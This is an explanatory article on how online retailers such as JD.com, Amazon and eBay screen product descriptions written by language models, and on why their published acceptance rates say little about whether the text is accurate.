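# Human screening of machine-generated marketing copy, and what an acceptance rate shows

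## How machine-written product text reaches a shop page

Online shops publish a great deal of text written by language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a large body of existing text and produce new text in response to an instruction. These models can write the title, bullet points and longer description on a product page, or the short advertisements beside search engine results. Often a person reads each text before it goes live and accepts or rejects it. Some platforms treat the share of texts accepted as their main sign that the system works.

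Machine-written retail text now takes many forms. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 69 writing tasks from JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, ranging from gift recommendations to delivery messages and customer-service replies. Product text and search advertisements are a small part of this range, but they are the part for which platforms have published figures on human screening.

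### Why platforms generate it, and from what

The argument for automation is mostly about volume. In *Automatic Product Copywriting for E-Commerce*, which describes an early system at JD.com, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out that human copywriters cannot keep up with the flow of new products, that their cost grows with the catalogue, and that each type of product needs writers with their own training. Search advertising had a slightly different problem, because marketers relied on templates too general to describe any particular product. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) give a typical template, "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the shopper's search term and the shop's name. Their system at Amazon writes separate text for each search term, in headlines of under 30 characters.

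Writing tools appeal to independent sellers because they save time. When Amazon announced one in 2023, it promised that sellers could enter one brief description instead of filling in many separate fields. On the company's current page for the tool, *Product listings with gen AI*, the co-owner of a gift business with over a thousand listings recalls redoing the whole catalogue before Christmas in hours, when manual work would have taken weeks. The time saving is believable, though the account is a testimonial on a sales page. It is unclear how closely anyone read a thousand listings in those hours.

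The model's input varies widely between systems. JD.com's early system used the product's title, its attributes (properties such as colour or material, and their values), the text in its images, and a summary of selected customer reviews. Amazon's tool for sellers can start from a few words, a picture or a web address. The advertising system starts from a search term, finds products that match it, and passes their titles and features to the model.

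The less information the model is given about a product, the more of the text has to come from its general knowledge of similar products. New products are difficult because they arrive every day without a description and, as Zhang and colleagues note, with very little information.

### A kettle, from draft to complaint

In an invented example, a supplier's record for an electric kettle contains a title, a capacity of 1.7 litres, a power of 2,200 watts, the phrases "stainless steel" and "automatic shut-off", two photographs, and eleven reviews, most of them about how fast the kettle boils. The kettle has a single wall, which gets hot, but nothing in the record describes how the walls are built.

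The model produces two drafts. A draft is any text from the model that the shop has not yet published. The first draft lists the kettle's capacity as 2.7 litres. A filter, an automatic check that runs before any person sees the text, compares the numbers in the draft with those in the record. It finds no 2.7 in the record and removes the draft.

The second draft reads, "Boils in no time, switches itself off, and the double-walled body stays cool to the touch." It contains no numbers or banned words, so it passes the filter and goes to human screening, the step at which a person accepts or rejects a draft before publication. The reviewer compares it with the product record. The reviews mention fast boiling and the attributes list the automatic shut-off. Nothing in the record mentions a double wall, but it is a plausible feature for a steel kettle, and the reviewer has several hundred drafts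 left to check, so they accept the draft. The text goes into the shop's database and then onto the product page. Three weeks later, a buyer writes to complain that they hurt their hand on the kettle.

JD.com's system also generates text, filters it, has people screen it and stores it, in that order. Elsewhere, sellers may do the screening themselves, and may spend very little time on it. Under Amazon's 2023 arrangement, sellers could refine the generated text or send it to the catalogue unchanged.

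The complaint is the only stage in this process where information comes from someone who has handled the kettle, and it is unreliable. A buyer who wraps a tea towel round the hot handle instead of complaining leaves no record, and a complaint about a burnt hand may go to the returns department without anyone connecting it to a sentence in the product description.

### What counts as a fault

Drafts go wrong in several ways, and the kettle can illustrate the main ones.

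| Kind of fault | In the kettle's text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented feature | "The double-walled body stays cool." | The kettle has one wall. |
| Exaggerated claim | "The last kettle you will ever need." | Nothing could support it. |
| Prohibited health or price claim | "Anti-bacterial interior, now 30% off." | The platform bans such phrases. |
| Wrong product | "Whistles on the hob when ready." | That describes a stovetop kettle. |
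| Poor style | "This kettle is a kettle for your kettle needs." | It is clumsy and tells the shopper nothing. |

Zhang and colleagues mention a draft that invented a foldable camera for the iPhone 11, and call such cases rare. Such errors were common in earlier models. *Stick to Facts* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba of an older generation of text generators, found that 48% of a leading system's outputs misstated the product. In its example, the input was a pair of blue, high-waisted Zara jeans, but the output praised black, low-waisted ones from Uniqlo. The 48% figure should not be applied to current models, which still make this type of error but write better prose.

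Text about the wrong product usually starts with a misunderstanding earlier in the process. An early version of Liu and colleagues' system wrote about ice hockey for the search term "Stanley Cup", when the shoppers wanted a fashionable brand of drinking cup. A reviewer who knew only the hockey trophy might not have noticed the mistake.

Other faults have little to do with truth. The guidelines for Amazon's search advertisements forbid any reference to sales or discounts, so "now 30% off" is a fault even when the discount is real. They also forbid text that narrows the audience without cause, such as "birthday gifts for kids" in answer to a search for "birthday gifts". A seller who posts on Amazon's British forum as Seller_J46Ruz3VzvWCV has quoted the company's list of phrases banned from bullet points on product pages, which includes "eco-friendly" and "anti-bacterial" as well as leftover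 placeholders such as "TBD" and "COPY PENDING". Amazon's *Sponsored Ads Guidelines and Acceptance Policies* also require an advertisement to match the page it leads to.

A faulty draft is one that a reviewer should reject under the platform's stated criteria. A program can apply some of those criteria by matching words, but others, such as the ban on exaggeration, need someone to decide how much praise is reasonable for the product.

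### Faithful text and true text

A draft can fail to match its source data or the product itself. People tend to call both errors "hallucination", but the difference matters a good deal for what human screening can achieve.

*Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, defines a hallucination as text that is unfaithful to the source, either because it contradicts the record or because nothing in the record supports it. Text that fits this definition can still be true. In one of the study's examples, the model filled in a colour that appeared nowhere in the source, but the product photograph, which the model had not seen, showed that the colour was right. In another, the number of pockets it gave for a tote bag was both unsupported and false. Someone with only the written record would have had equal grounds for rejecting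 either claim.

The definition assumes, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, that the source data describe the product correctly, but the data are often wrong. If a supplier enters 1.7 litres for a kettle that holds 1.5, every draft that repeats "1.7 litres" is faithful to the source but wrong, and the filter will approve it because it matches. The furniture retailer Wayfair built a separate AI system to review its catalogue of about 30 million items and correct the product details, according to PYMNTS's *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (2026), which suggests that the errors were more than occasional.

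The problem gets worse when a model also produces the source data. eBay has a tool that identifies an item from a seller's photograph and then fills in the listing. Morton (2026), in *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints*, describes a test in which the tool mistook a mousepad with a sea turtle on it for a ceramic plaque. The title and item details were based on that identification, so they were wrong but consistent with each other, and checking one against the other would not have revealed the error. *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its measure of hallucination, which compares the text with attributes the model predicted and cannot guarantee that the text matches the picture.

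It is also sometimes unclear whether the product data supports a claim. When Jiang and colleagues had a model suggest "walking" as the recommended use for a sandal, their automatic method flagged this as unsupported, but the human annotators accepted it as common sense. Amazon's 2023 announcement presented this kind of inference as a selling point, with the example that its models could infer that a table is round because its specifications list a diameter. That inference seems safe. Inferring that a kettle is double-walled because it is steel is not safe, and a reviewer with a long queue has to tell the two apart in a few seconds.

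A reviewer who compares drafts with the product record can, at best, catch text that doesn't match the record. To catch errors copied from the record, someone has to look at the product's photograph or, better, the actual product.

### The acceptance rate and the reviewer's two mistakes

The acceptance rate (A) is the number of drafts reviewers accept divided by the number they receive over a stated period. JD.com, for example, calculates it daily.

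If a model produces 1,000 drafts for kitchen goods, the filter removes 100, and the reviewers accept 810 of the remaining 900, the acceptance rate A is 810 divided by 900, or 90%. Dividing by all 1,000 drafts would give 81%, which reflects the combined effect of the model, the filter and the reviewers. Anyone comparing two companies' rates needs to know which denominator each one used.

A reviewer can err by accepting a faulty draft or by rejecting a sound one. Liu and colleagues, who compare an automatic judge's verdicts with those of people, call unacceptable text that the judge accepts "concerned" and good text that it rejects "wasted". Rejecting a sound draft costs the shop some money and leaves the product without its description for a while, but shoppers never know. If a faulty draft is accepted, the public sees it, and Jiang and colleagues say the consequences range from an annoyed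 customer to legal trouble, which could arise if a toy's listing lacks its choking warning.

A doesn't show whether a reviewer has rejected sound drafts or accepted faulty ones. Suppose that 90 of Tuesday's 900 drafts were faulty. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 90, so A is 90%. A reviewer who rejects 90 sound drafts and accepts all the faulty ones also produces an A of 90%, but one in nine of the published texts is faulty. A shop needs information beyond the rate to tell which of these reviewers it has.

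### January 2024: titles that nobody had read

Machine-written product text can reach a shop page with no screening at all. In January 2024, Amazon shoppers found a chest of drawers whose title began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and went on to cite OpenAI's use policy. A seller had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for a product title, and the chatbot's refusal had gone into the title field.

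Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* collected more Amazon listings that contained unedited machine output. A bamboo lounger and a recliner had AI refusal messages as names. The listing for a piece of polyurethane hose contained a message that the task would require trademarked brand names. The description of a set of outdoor chairs listed their suitable uses as "task 1", "task 2" and "task 3", which were unfilled slots in a template. ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) reported the same phrases on eBay and attributed them to sellers who generated thousands of titles and descriptions and posted them without catching the errors.

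Amazon removed the listings that contained AI refusal messages and told reporters that it was "further enhancing" its systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the incident in its public record of AI incidents as *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024). "Flood" is probably too strong, since PYMNTS's *Scammers’ AI Mistakes on Display in Amazon Product Descriptions*, drawing on a report in Ars Technica, reported that the errors affected only a handful of products. It also noted that writing a listing with a chatbot did not break Amazon's policies.

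A refusal message in a title is about the easiest error to catch. Anyone who glances at the page sees it, and a filter that searches for "cannot fulfill this request" will remove it for good. The chest of drawers was also listed as having two drawers when the picture showed three, but that error drew much less attention. A phrase search can't find it, and on a page with a sensible title it would probably have stayed up. The famous listings are therefore good evidence that some sellers read nothing before publishing, but they are little help in estimating how many wrong drawer counts were on the site.

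AI refusal messages no longer turn up in product titles, but listings still carry text that their supposed authors never saw. *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, November 2026) reported new rules against AI-generated listings at Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods. At Amazon, the company's own software has caused problems. *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon. Around Christmas 2025 she found that Amazon had copied her products into listings generated by an experimental AI tool and was placing orders with her on its customers' behalf. She welcomed the new orders until customers began to complain about mismatches, which left her answering for text she had never had the chance to reject. Another merchant told Modern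 Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2026) that after Amazon said it had taken her listings down, shells of them remained, with jumbled titles and descriptions. Her survey of other brands drew 145 responses from businesses that believed the same had happened to them.

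## JD.com's screening and its daily acceptance rate

In 2021, JD.com had people check the text that its models wrote for a prominent part of its site, unlike the sellers who published refusal messages without reading them. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, name the daily acceptance rate as its key performance indicator.

The language models involved predate ChatGPT, and any current model writes better. The screening procedure is less dated, because a shop using a 2026 model still has to decide who reads the output and what to count.

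### From the product database to the shop page

JD calls the system Automatic Product Copywriting Generation (APCG). It wrote mainly for HaoHuo ("Discovery Goods"), a recommendation channel where each product appears with a short title, three pictures and a description. APCG wrote only the description. Professional copywriters also worked on the channel but tended to choose popular products. APCG covered obscure ones too, which a reviewer is less likely to know about.

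The system first fetches the products that need a description from JD's database, and a model then writes a draft. JD used two kinds of model. One, a "transformer-pointer network", either picks each word from its general vocabulary or copies it from the product's data, with probabilities learned in training. Copying helps with unfamiliar words and model names, but the network can still easily add details that aren't in the data when it uses its general vocabulary. JD trained a separate network of this kind for each product category. It first trained the other model on its existing product descriptions, with tasks such as putting shuffled sentences back in order. This model could write for every category but cost more to run, so JD used it mainly for new products and for categories with few training examples.

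The draft then goes through a filter with two parts. For the first, JD collects the words and numbers associated with each product into dictionaries and builds rules from them for each category. The rules apply to combinations of terms, not single words. In the example of the iPhone 11 with the "foldable" camera, the original Chinese describes a camera that rises out of the phone's body, as it did on several rival phones of the period. A rule can remove a draft that combines "iPhone 11" with that kind of camera and still allow the word "camera" elsewhere. But the rule has to exist already, so the double-walled kettle would get through unless the dictionaries happened to cover kettle walls.

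The other part checks grammar. JD trained several models for this and combined them with AdaBoost, which gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers. This removes the clumsy drafts, which a reviewer would spot fastest, so the faulty drafts that remain tend to read well.

Human reviewers see the remaining drafts. The system stores the ones they approve in a database, and the Discovery Goods channel displays them directly to shoppers. JD retrains its models every day on new data from the platform. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether those data include the reviewers' decisions. That would matter because a model that learns from accepted text may learn whatever the reviewers let through.

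The same models also power a writing assistant for sellers, mostly those who promote products in live broadcasts. More than 2,000 merchants had used it by September 2021. A seller enters a product and can edit the text that comes back, so the seller does the screening. To save time, the assistant first checks the database and returns an existing description if there is one. A description accepted by mistake could therefore reach shoppers twice, on the product's page and in a broadcast where a virtual presenter reads it aloud.

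### Four drafts in five

Reviewers accepted 80% of the drafts on an average day. Daily uploads to the database peaked at 28,570. APCG generated 2.53 million descriptions between February and September 2021.

The 80% acceptance rate applies to drafts that had already passed the filter, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many it removed. If it removed half, about 40% of all the models' drafts were acceptable, and if it removed 5%, about 76% were.

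When the acceptance rate becomes low, staff review the rejected descriptions by hand and fix the model based on what they find. The system had needed no other major maintenance since its launch.

Reading the rejected drafts when the acceptance rate drops is a reasonable way to find out why reviewers dislike a model's output. If the model starts calling every phone waterproof and the reviewers notice, the rate drops and whoever reads the rejected drafts will see the cause within minutes. If the reviewers don't notice, the rate doesn't change. The rule never requires anyone to check the accepted drafts, even when the rate drops.

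### How many people this takes

The 28,570 figure could count either approved drafts or all drafts submitted for review. JD stores only approved drafts, so "uploads to the descriptions database" should mean approved ones. But Zhang and colleagues apply the acceptance rate to that figure in the same sentence, which suggests it counts submissions.

If 28,570 is the number approved on a busy day, reviewers screened 28,570 divided by 0.8, or about 35,700 drafts. At an assumed 30 seconds each, that comes to 298 hours of work, or about 37 eight-hour shifts with no breaks. If 28,570 is the number submitted, the work falls to 30 shifts and only about 22,900 texts went live. The assumed time per draft matters far more than the ambiguity does:

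| Assumed time per draft | Shifts if 28,570 drafts were approved | Shifts if 28,570 drafts were submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 37 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 74 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 372 | 298 |

The busiest day was also far from typical. The 2.53 million descriptions average about 11,900 a day over roughly 212 days. If those were also approved texts, reviewers screened about 14,900 drafts on an average day, which takes between 15 and 16 shifts at 30 seconds per draft. Without extra help, a team of that size would have had 12 or 13 seconds per draft on the busiest day.

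Zhang and colleagues put the system's peak output at the productivity of "thousands of human experts". If that is even roughly right, JD could have checked the drafts much more carefully. Five minutes per draft is enough to open the product page, look at the photographs and compare each claim, and checking at that pace would have taken fewer than 400 people on the busiest day. It would also have cost ten times as much as a 30-second check, and the acceptance rate would not have shown any benefit from the extra spending.

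### What JD has not published

An outsider would need several more facts to interpret the 80%. Zhang and colleagues do not report:

- the criteria on which reviewers accept or reject a draft;
- who the reviewers are, and whether more than one person sees each draft;
- how long a reviewer spends on a draft;
- what level of the rate counts as low, or how much it normally varies from day to day;
- any audit, meaning a second and more careful check of a sample of the accepted texts.

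JD may well have had all of these in some form, but the revised version that Zou, Zhang and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* in 2023 still doesn't describe any of them. It gives more detail on how the models were trained, marks which differences between models are statistically significant, and adds that the ten volunteers who compared the models before launch were native speakers of Chinese. It repeats the 80%, the 28,570 and the maintenance rule unchanged.

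*Automatic Generation of Product-Image Sequence in E-commerce* (Fan, Shang and colleagues, 2022), from another team at JD, describes how reviewers screen pictures for the same Discovery Goods channel. The reviewers follow detailed image standards. When they reject a set of pictures, they name the rule it broke, and they may also note which picture was at fault and where. These records are much more informative than a count of rejections, and Fan and colleagues used them to train their classifier. The text reviewers may have had a similar rulebook.

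Reviewers rejected 13.6% of the picture sets, an acceptance rate of 86.4%. The classifier estimates how likely each set is to be acceptable, and only sets above a threshold go to a reviewer. JD could raise the acceptance rate by raising the threshold, without producing better pictures, so the rate doesn't show that its pictures were better than its descriptions.

The rate changed even more for an advertising system that writes one text for a combination of products, such as a sofa and a coffee table. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Multi-product Advertising Copywriting Generation for E-Commerce*, report that the approval rate in human screening rose from 20% to 88% over several rounds of work on the training data. The team found three main problems in these data, which professional copywriters had written: forbidden phrases, adverts that failed to cover all the products,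 and adverts that were too simple. None of these problems concerns whether a claim is true. In one of the team's before-and-after examples, the old advert offers an air fryer for an extra 99 yuan, which breaks the ban on promotional wording. The new one has no price but promises that a water purifier "lets you drink safely", a health claim that somebody ought to check.

An acceptance rate can more than quadruple because the drafts now follow the house style. That is an improvement for the shop, but the higher rate gives a buyer little evidence about whether the water is safe.

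### Clicks, purchases and the 213% figure

JD also tested whether APCG's descriptions led to more sales. The team picked about 500,000 products in 20 categories and ran an A/B test. More than five million people visited the channel during the test. Half saw descriptions from JD's previous text generator, and half saw descriptions from the transformer-pointer network.

The new descriptions raised the click-through rate (clicks divided by page views) by 3.44% and the conversion rate (purchases divided by clicks) by 3.40%. If both are relative increases, as seems likely, purchases per page view rose by about 7%. In a further test, the pre-trained model beat the transformer-pointer network by 1.3% on clicks and 0.8% on purchases.

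These are the best-supported results in the account, since the two groups saw the same products at the same time. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error or test dates, but with millions of visitors the larger differences are probably not due to chance. The tests measure persuasion. Both groups read machine-written text, so the tests don't compare machines with copywriters. They also don't compare accurate descriptions with inaccurate ones. A kettle that gets hot would probably sell better if its description said it "stays cool to the touch". Figures for returns and complaints would have been more informative about accuracy, but the account has none.

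The comparison before launch may show the same gap. Ten volunteers rated four models on fluency, diversity and relevance to the product. The transformer-pointer network scored lowest on relevance, with 1.84 against 1.90 for the older generator. The difference is small and may be noise. Still, JD deployed the network, and it beat the older generator on clicks and sales despite its lower relevance score.

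Zhang and colleagues report that the "accumulated" gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold through the system, had improved by 213.42% by September 2021 compared with February, the launch month. This is the most striking number but also the weakest evidence. Sales through a new system grow as it covers more products, whether or not its text is any good, and there is no control group to show what would have happened without it. Seasonal events also complicate the comparison, since the Lunar New Year fell in February 2021 and JD holds its big anniversary sale in June.

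The word "accumulated" is also hard to take literally. If sales had stayed flat for seven months, the running total would be seven times the first month's figure, an increase of 600%. An increase of only 213% would mean that sales fell sharply after launch. Presumably the figure compares one month with another, in which case monthly sales roughly tripled. Elsewhere the same account calls the growth "year-on-year", although the system did not exist a year earlier. The reported year-on-year gains of 4.22% in clicks and 3.61% in conversions are closer in size to the experimental results, but they also compare different periods, so the experiments are better evidence.

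### A second system and its "validness" score

*Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes EPCCG, another system for writing product descriptions, which JD deployed on Discovery Goods in October 2021. Each description covers one chosen aspect of a product, such as a laptop's battery or cooling, so JD can show different descriptions to different shoppers.

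EPCCG corrects drafts that conflict with the product data, whereas APCG removes them. A program finds common attributes in the text, looks up their values in JD's product database and overwrites any that differ. If a draft gave a kettle's capacity as 2.7 litres and the database listed 1.7, the program would change the figure and the draft would go on to the reviewers. This saves drafts that are otherwise fine, but if the database is wrong, the program can overwrite a correct number. A separate classifier removes drafts that are about the wrong aspect.

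People then judge whether each text is valid and informative enough to display online, a measure Guo and colleagues call "validness". Scores ranged from 93.88% to 96.29% across six model variants, and JD's chosen version scored highest. After launch, validness became a metric for the live system. Because a single judgment covers both validity and informativeness, a false text and a dull one can count equally against the model.

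Guo and colleagues don't report how many texts people judged, so the small differences between variants are hard to interpret. Two of the variants scored 96.29% and 96.10%. People would have to judge about 78,000 texts from each variant for a gap that size to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The gap between the best and worst variants is more believable, since about 600 texts from each would be enough.

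The scores varied more between products than between models. Women's clothing scored 91.40%, computers 95.06%, skin care 96.25%, mobile phones 96.29% and home appliances 99.45%. Guo and colleagues attribute the result for appliances to their standardised attributes, which give the model cleaner data, and this is probably part of the reason. But one of their sample texts includes the claim that a "D-type evaporator" improves a refrigerator's cooling, and a reviewer who has never heard of a D-type evaporator has no obvious reason to object, whereas most people can see when a dress is not the colour described. A high score alone doesn't show whether the drafts were good or just hard to fault.

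The two systems had different filters, and neither team published its reviewers' instructions, so the rise from 80% to 96% doesn't establish progress. The systems also operated at different scales. EPCCG had delivered 56,000 texts when Guo and colleagues wrote, about as many as APCG produced in two busy days.

### Where JD relies on something else

Even in 2021, JD did not have people screen everything. *Intelligent Online Selling Point Extraction for E-Commerce Recommendation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that had produced more than 100 million "selling points", the short phrases that appear beside recommended products. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take about 104,000 eight-hour shifts. The paper describes no human screening of individual phrases. Models select them, and JD then compares their click rates with those of a control group and removes the ones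 that do badly. The team admits that some phrases contained wrong attribute values and that others drew on customers' complaints about the product. Filtering by clicks will eventually remove a phrase that repeats a complaint, because it puts people off, but a wrong value that makes the product sound better could stay up indefinitely.

JD has trained a model to inspect generated advertising pictures. According to *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback* (2024), the model learned from over a million human-labelled pictures, and if a new picture fails its check, the system generates another. The team's target is the "available rate", the share of generated pictures that are fit to use. This is close to an acceptance rate, except that a model replaces the human reviewer.

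JD's current writing tools are mostly for merchants. JD Retail Technology's *How JD’s “JingDianDian” AI Platform Revolutionizes E‑commerce Content Creation* describes a tool that makes pictures, videos and marketing copy for more than 350,000 merchants and handles over ten million AI calls a day. The tool retrieves product facts before it writes, to reduce made-up details, and JD continuously tunes it using clicks, purchases and feedback. The article doesn't mention human screening or an acceptance rate.

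The newest account is a company announcement from September 2026, *首批京麦AI专家团发布，京东用AI驱动商家确定增长* (DoNews, 2026). It covers Jingmai, JD's control panel for merchants, which now has more than 60 AI tools, including managed publishing of product information and bulk editing across a whole shop. JD says that 1.5 million merchants have used the tools. Merchants must authorise every operation, and each operation leaves a traceable record. JD says it aims to move gradually towards running entire shops for merchants.

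Authorisation is, at least in principle, a weaker safeguard than the 2021 screening, because a merchant can authorise changes to a thousand descriptions without reading any of them. JD has also long used a looser measure for its merchant tools. Wang (2020), in *Behind the Scenes*, a post on the company's blog, reported a 90% "adoption rate" for product videos from an earlier generator but did not explain what a merchant had to do to adopt one.

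## What Amazon and eBay count when sellers accept a draft

At JD.com, reviewers screened each draft before shoppers saw it. Amazon and eBay mostly leave screening to the seller. The seller requests a draft, may or may not read it, makes any changes and submits the listing.

A seller has some advantages over JD.com's reviewers. Someone who stocks kettles can boil one and find out that the wall gets hot. They may also have 20 drafts to read instead of several hundred. But they earn money when the kettle sells, and "stays cool to the touch" helps sell it. Some sellers never handle their goods, which go straight from a supplier to a warehouse, so they have no more information about the wall than the model has. The platforms' published acceptance rates don't show how well sellers check drafts, partly because "accept" has meant several different things.

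### Amazon's 80% and Amazon's 90%

Five acceptance rates for Amazon's AI tools have appeared since 2024. Three come from company announcements, the latest being Westmoreland's *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (2026). The fourth is in *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The fifth is in *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient*, the research firm EMARKETER's summary of a product launch.

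| Date | Users | What sellers accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 100,000 | Suggested attributes, "with minimal edits" | Nearly 80% | Amazon |
| 8 May 2025 | Over 900,000 | "AI-generated content", "with little to no edits" | About 90% | Amazon |
| 30 May 2025 | Over 900,000 | Listing drafts, "with minimal edits" | Nearly 80% | AWS |
| September 2025 | 1.3 million | The AI's draft of a listing | Over 90% | EMARKETER |
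| September 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | An AI assistant's recommendations | Over 90% | Westmoreland |

One "nearly 80%" figure counts single attributes and the other counts whole listings, so together they don't show that acceptance held steady while the number of users grew ninefold. Each listing has more than 50 attributes, according to AWS. Accepting 80% of 50 suggested attributes would mean that sellers change or delete ten in the average listing, whereas accepting 80% of whole drafts would mean that four listings in five need only minimal edits.

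The second result would be much better. If "minimal" means changing at most two of 50 attributes, accepted drafts keep at least 96% of their attributes. If sellers also keep half the attributes in the remaining drafts, the acceptance rate is about 87% for attributes, compared with 80% for drafts.

A difference in units might therefore explain why Amazon reported both 90% and 80% within about three weeks in May 2025, for what seems to be the same group of sellers. "AI-generated content" could mean single attributes, which would have a higher acceptance rate than whole drafts. A simpler explanation is that AWS reused the number from 2024 and reworded it. EMARKETER's September figure of over 90% for drafts makes this simpler explanation somewhat more likely.

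Neither 80% statement defines a minimal edit. The 2024 announcement also doesn't specify whether the 80% includes attributes in drafts that sellers abandoned. It reports that sellers were submitting "the majority" of AI-generated listings, which could be 55% or 95%. If sellers submitted 60% of listings and accepted 80% of the attributes in those, they used 48% of everything the tool suggested.

By 2025 a seller could also upload a spreadsheet and get drafts for every product in it. If an acceptance rate counts drafts, a seller who approves 5,000 listings from one spreadsheet affects the rate more than a thousand sellers who each read one listing closely.

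As at JD.com, sellers don't see everything the model produces. AWS describes a second language model that checks the attributes the first one generates, and automatic tests that send failed listings back for another attempt. The seller's acceptance rate covers only the drafts that pass these checks.

The figure for 2026 has little to do with product text because it covers recommendations from Seller Assistant, an AI tool that advises on stock, prices and advertising as well as listings. A seller who agrees to reorder stock, for example, has accepted a recommendation. Amazon's report on its independent sellers for 2025 likewise applies "over 90%" to the assistant's recommended actions. But PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports the rate alongside the 12 million listings that Amazon's writing tools produced that year, so a reader could easily conclude that sellers had approved nine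 in ten of those listings. That may be true, given EMARKETER's figure, but the rate in Amazon's report is for the assistant's recommended actions.

Amazon's current guide for sellers lists acceptance rates among its measures of listing quality, along with automated data scores, seller feedback and manual audits. The audits would be by far the most useful to an outsider, but the guide doesn't include their results. Amazon claims in the guide that AI tools raise "overall listing quality" by 40%. If acceptance contributes to that score, the improvement partly reflects sellers clicking "accept" more often.

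### eBay's 95%, and the sellers it leaves out

eBay introduced a tool in 2023 that used OpenAI's technology to write a description from details such as an item's brand, colour and condition. Xiaodi Zhang, an eBay vice president, told Digital Commerce 360 that about 30% of the sellers shown the tool used it, and that 95% of those accepted at least part of the description.

Multiplying the two gives 28.5%, so fewer than three in ten sellers who saw the tool kept any of its text. Some of the rest may have had a description ready or not noticed the button, rather than disliked the tool. But the sellers who choose to try a writing tool are probably those most inclined to use what it writes, so a rate based on them will overstate how willing sellers in general are to use its text.

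"At least part" is also a generous standard, since a seller who deletes four sentences out of five and keeps "Great condition" still counts. Zhang herself called the tool "a little flowery", so sellers probably deleted much of the praise. eBay's account also includes an 80% figure, but it is a customer satisfaction score and shouldn't be compared with JD.com's or Amazon's 80%.

eBay's more recent figures are about volume and speed. Morton, in *eBay Main Street Touts AI For Small Business*, reports the company's claim that more than 10 million sellers had used its generative AI features by 2025, to create over 300 million listings. eBay also says that nearly half of sellers using its newest listing tool list more than one item an hour. As Morton points out, the totals don't show whether the listings were accurate or whether sellers went on using the tools after trying them.

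### When the seller doesn't answer

If a seller asks Amazon to draft a new listing and then ignores the draft, it isn't published. Amazon also proposes changes to live listings, and it publishes those changes if the seller ignores them.

In *Is this Amazon email real?*, Seller_fuYxWeUGu0dIM quotes a 2024 email in which Amazon told a brand's representative that AI had prepared new content for the brand's products. Amazon would keep the old text if the representative disagreed, but would publish the new text if they took no action by 23 September.

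Amazon later made this a standing arrangement through a page called Review Listing Changes. According to *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand’s product detail pages*, brands have 14 days to approve or dispute an AI suggestion, after which Amazon publishes it automatically. Brands can still object afterwards. *Review Listing Changes Tool*, a guide by Michelle_Amazon on the company's forum, repeats the deadline and adds that Amazon permanently excludes prices and "legally sensitive attributes" from automated changes. That exclusion should prevent some of the worst outcomes, depending on what Amazon considers legally sensitive.

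Amazon greatly expanded the system's role in 2026, when it cut the maximum length of most product titles to 75 characters. According to Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026), AI versions would gradually replace any titles still too long after that date. Brand owners again had 14 days to review each AI version. PPC Land noted that sellers without a registered brand don't appear to get a review period before publication.

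A brand owner's silence therefore has the same effect as acceptance, although Amazon doesn't call it that in its notices. None of the acceptance rates in the table comes with a statement on whether it includes text published this way, so an analyst shouldn't assume either.

A seller's silence is poor evidence that anyone read the draft. One seller replied to the guide asking for an email whenever a change was waiting, to avoid checking the page every day. Another reported, a few weeks before the new title rule began, that the link to the review page led somewhere else. Such complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how often the system fails, but they do show that a brand owner can miss the deadline without forming an opinion of the draft.

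Some sellers preferred the new arrangement to the old one. In the thread about the 2024 email, a seller of handmade wooden goods recalled that Amazon's software had listed the material as plastic, and that correcting it had taken repeated support cases. The seller was glad to be able to refuse a change before it went live.

EcommerceBytes' *Amazon’s New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that sellers had updated more than 984 million titles since June. Few of these updates can have resulted from sellers not responding, because a 14-day period that began on 27 July would only just have ended on 10 August, and Amazon published the count before then. But the total may well include both titles that sellers wrote themselves and AI suggestions that they applied in one click, and Amazon gave no breakdown.

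### One batch, four acceptance rates

Suppose a platform writes new descriptions for 1,000 products and gives the brand owners 14 days to respond. The owners accept 420 unchanged and another 230 after changing a few words. They rewrite 180 heavily but keep at least a sentence of each, and they reject 70. They don't respond to the remaining 100, and the platform publishes those.

| What counts as accepted | Drafts | Acceptance rate |
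|---|---|---|
| Approved without any edit | 420 | 42% |
| Approved with light edits or none | 650 | 65% |
| Approved with any part kept | 830 | 83% |
| Not objected to | 930 | 93% |

A press office could truthfully publish any of these rates. Amazon's "minimal edits" resembles the second definition, and eBay's "at least part" resembles the third. JD.com's 80% probably fits the first, since its reviewers seem to have approved or rejected each draft as a whole. The rates also depend on which drafts are in the denominator. If the platform leaves out the 100 unanswered drafts, the share with any part kept rises from 83% to 92%.

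In total, 520 descriptions go live exactly as the model wrote them, including 420 approved without edits and 100 that nobody answered. None of the four rates contains this total.

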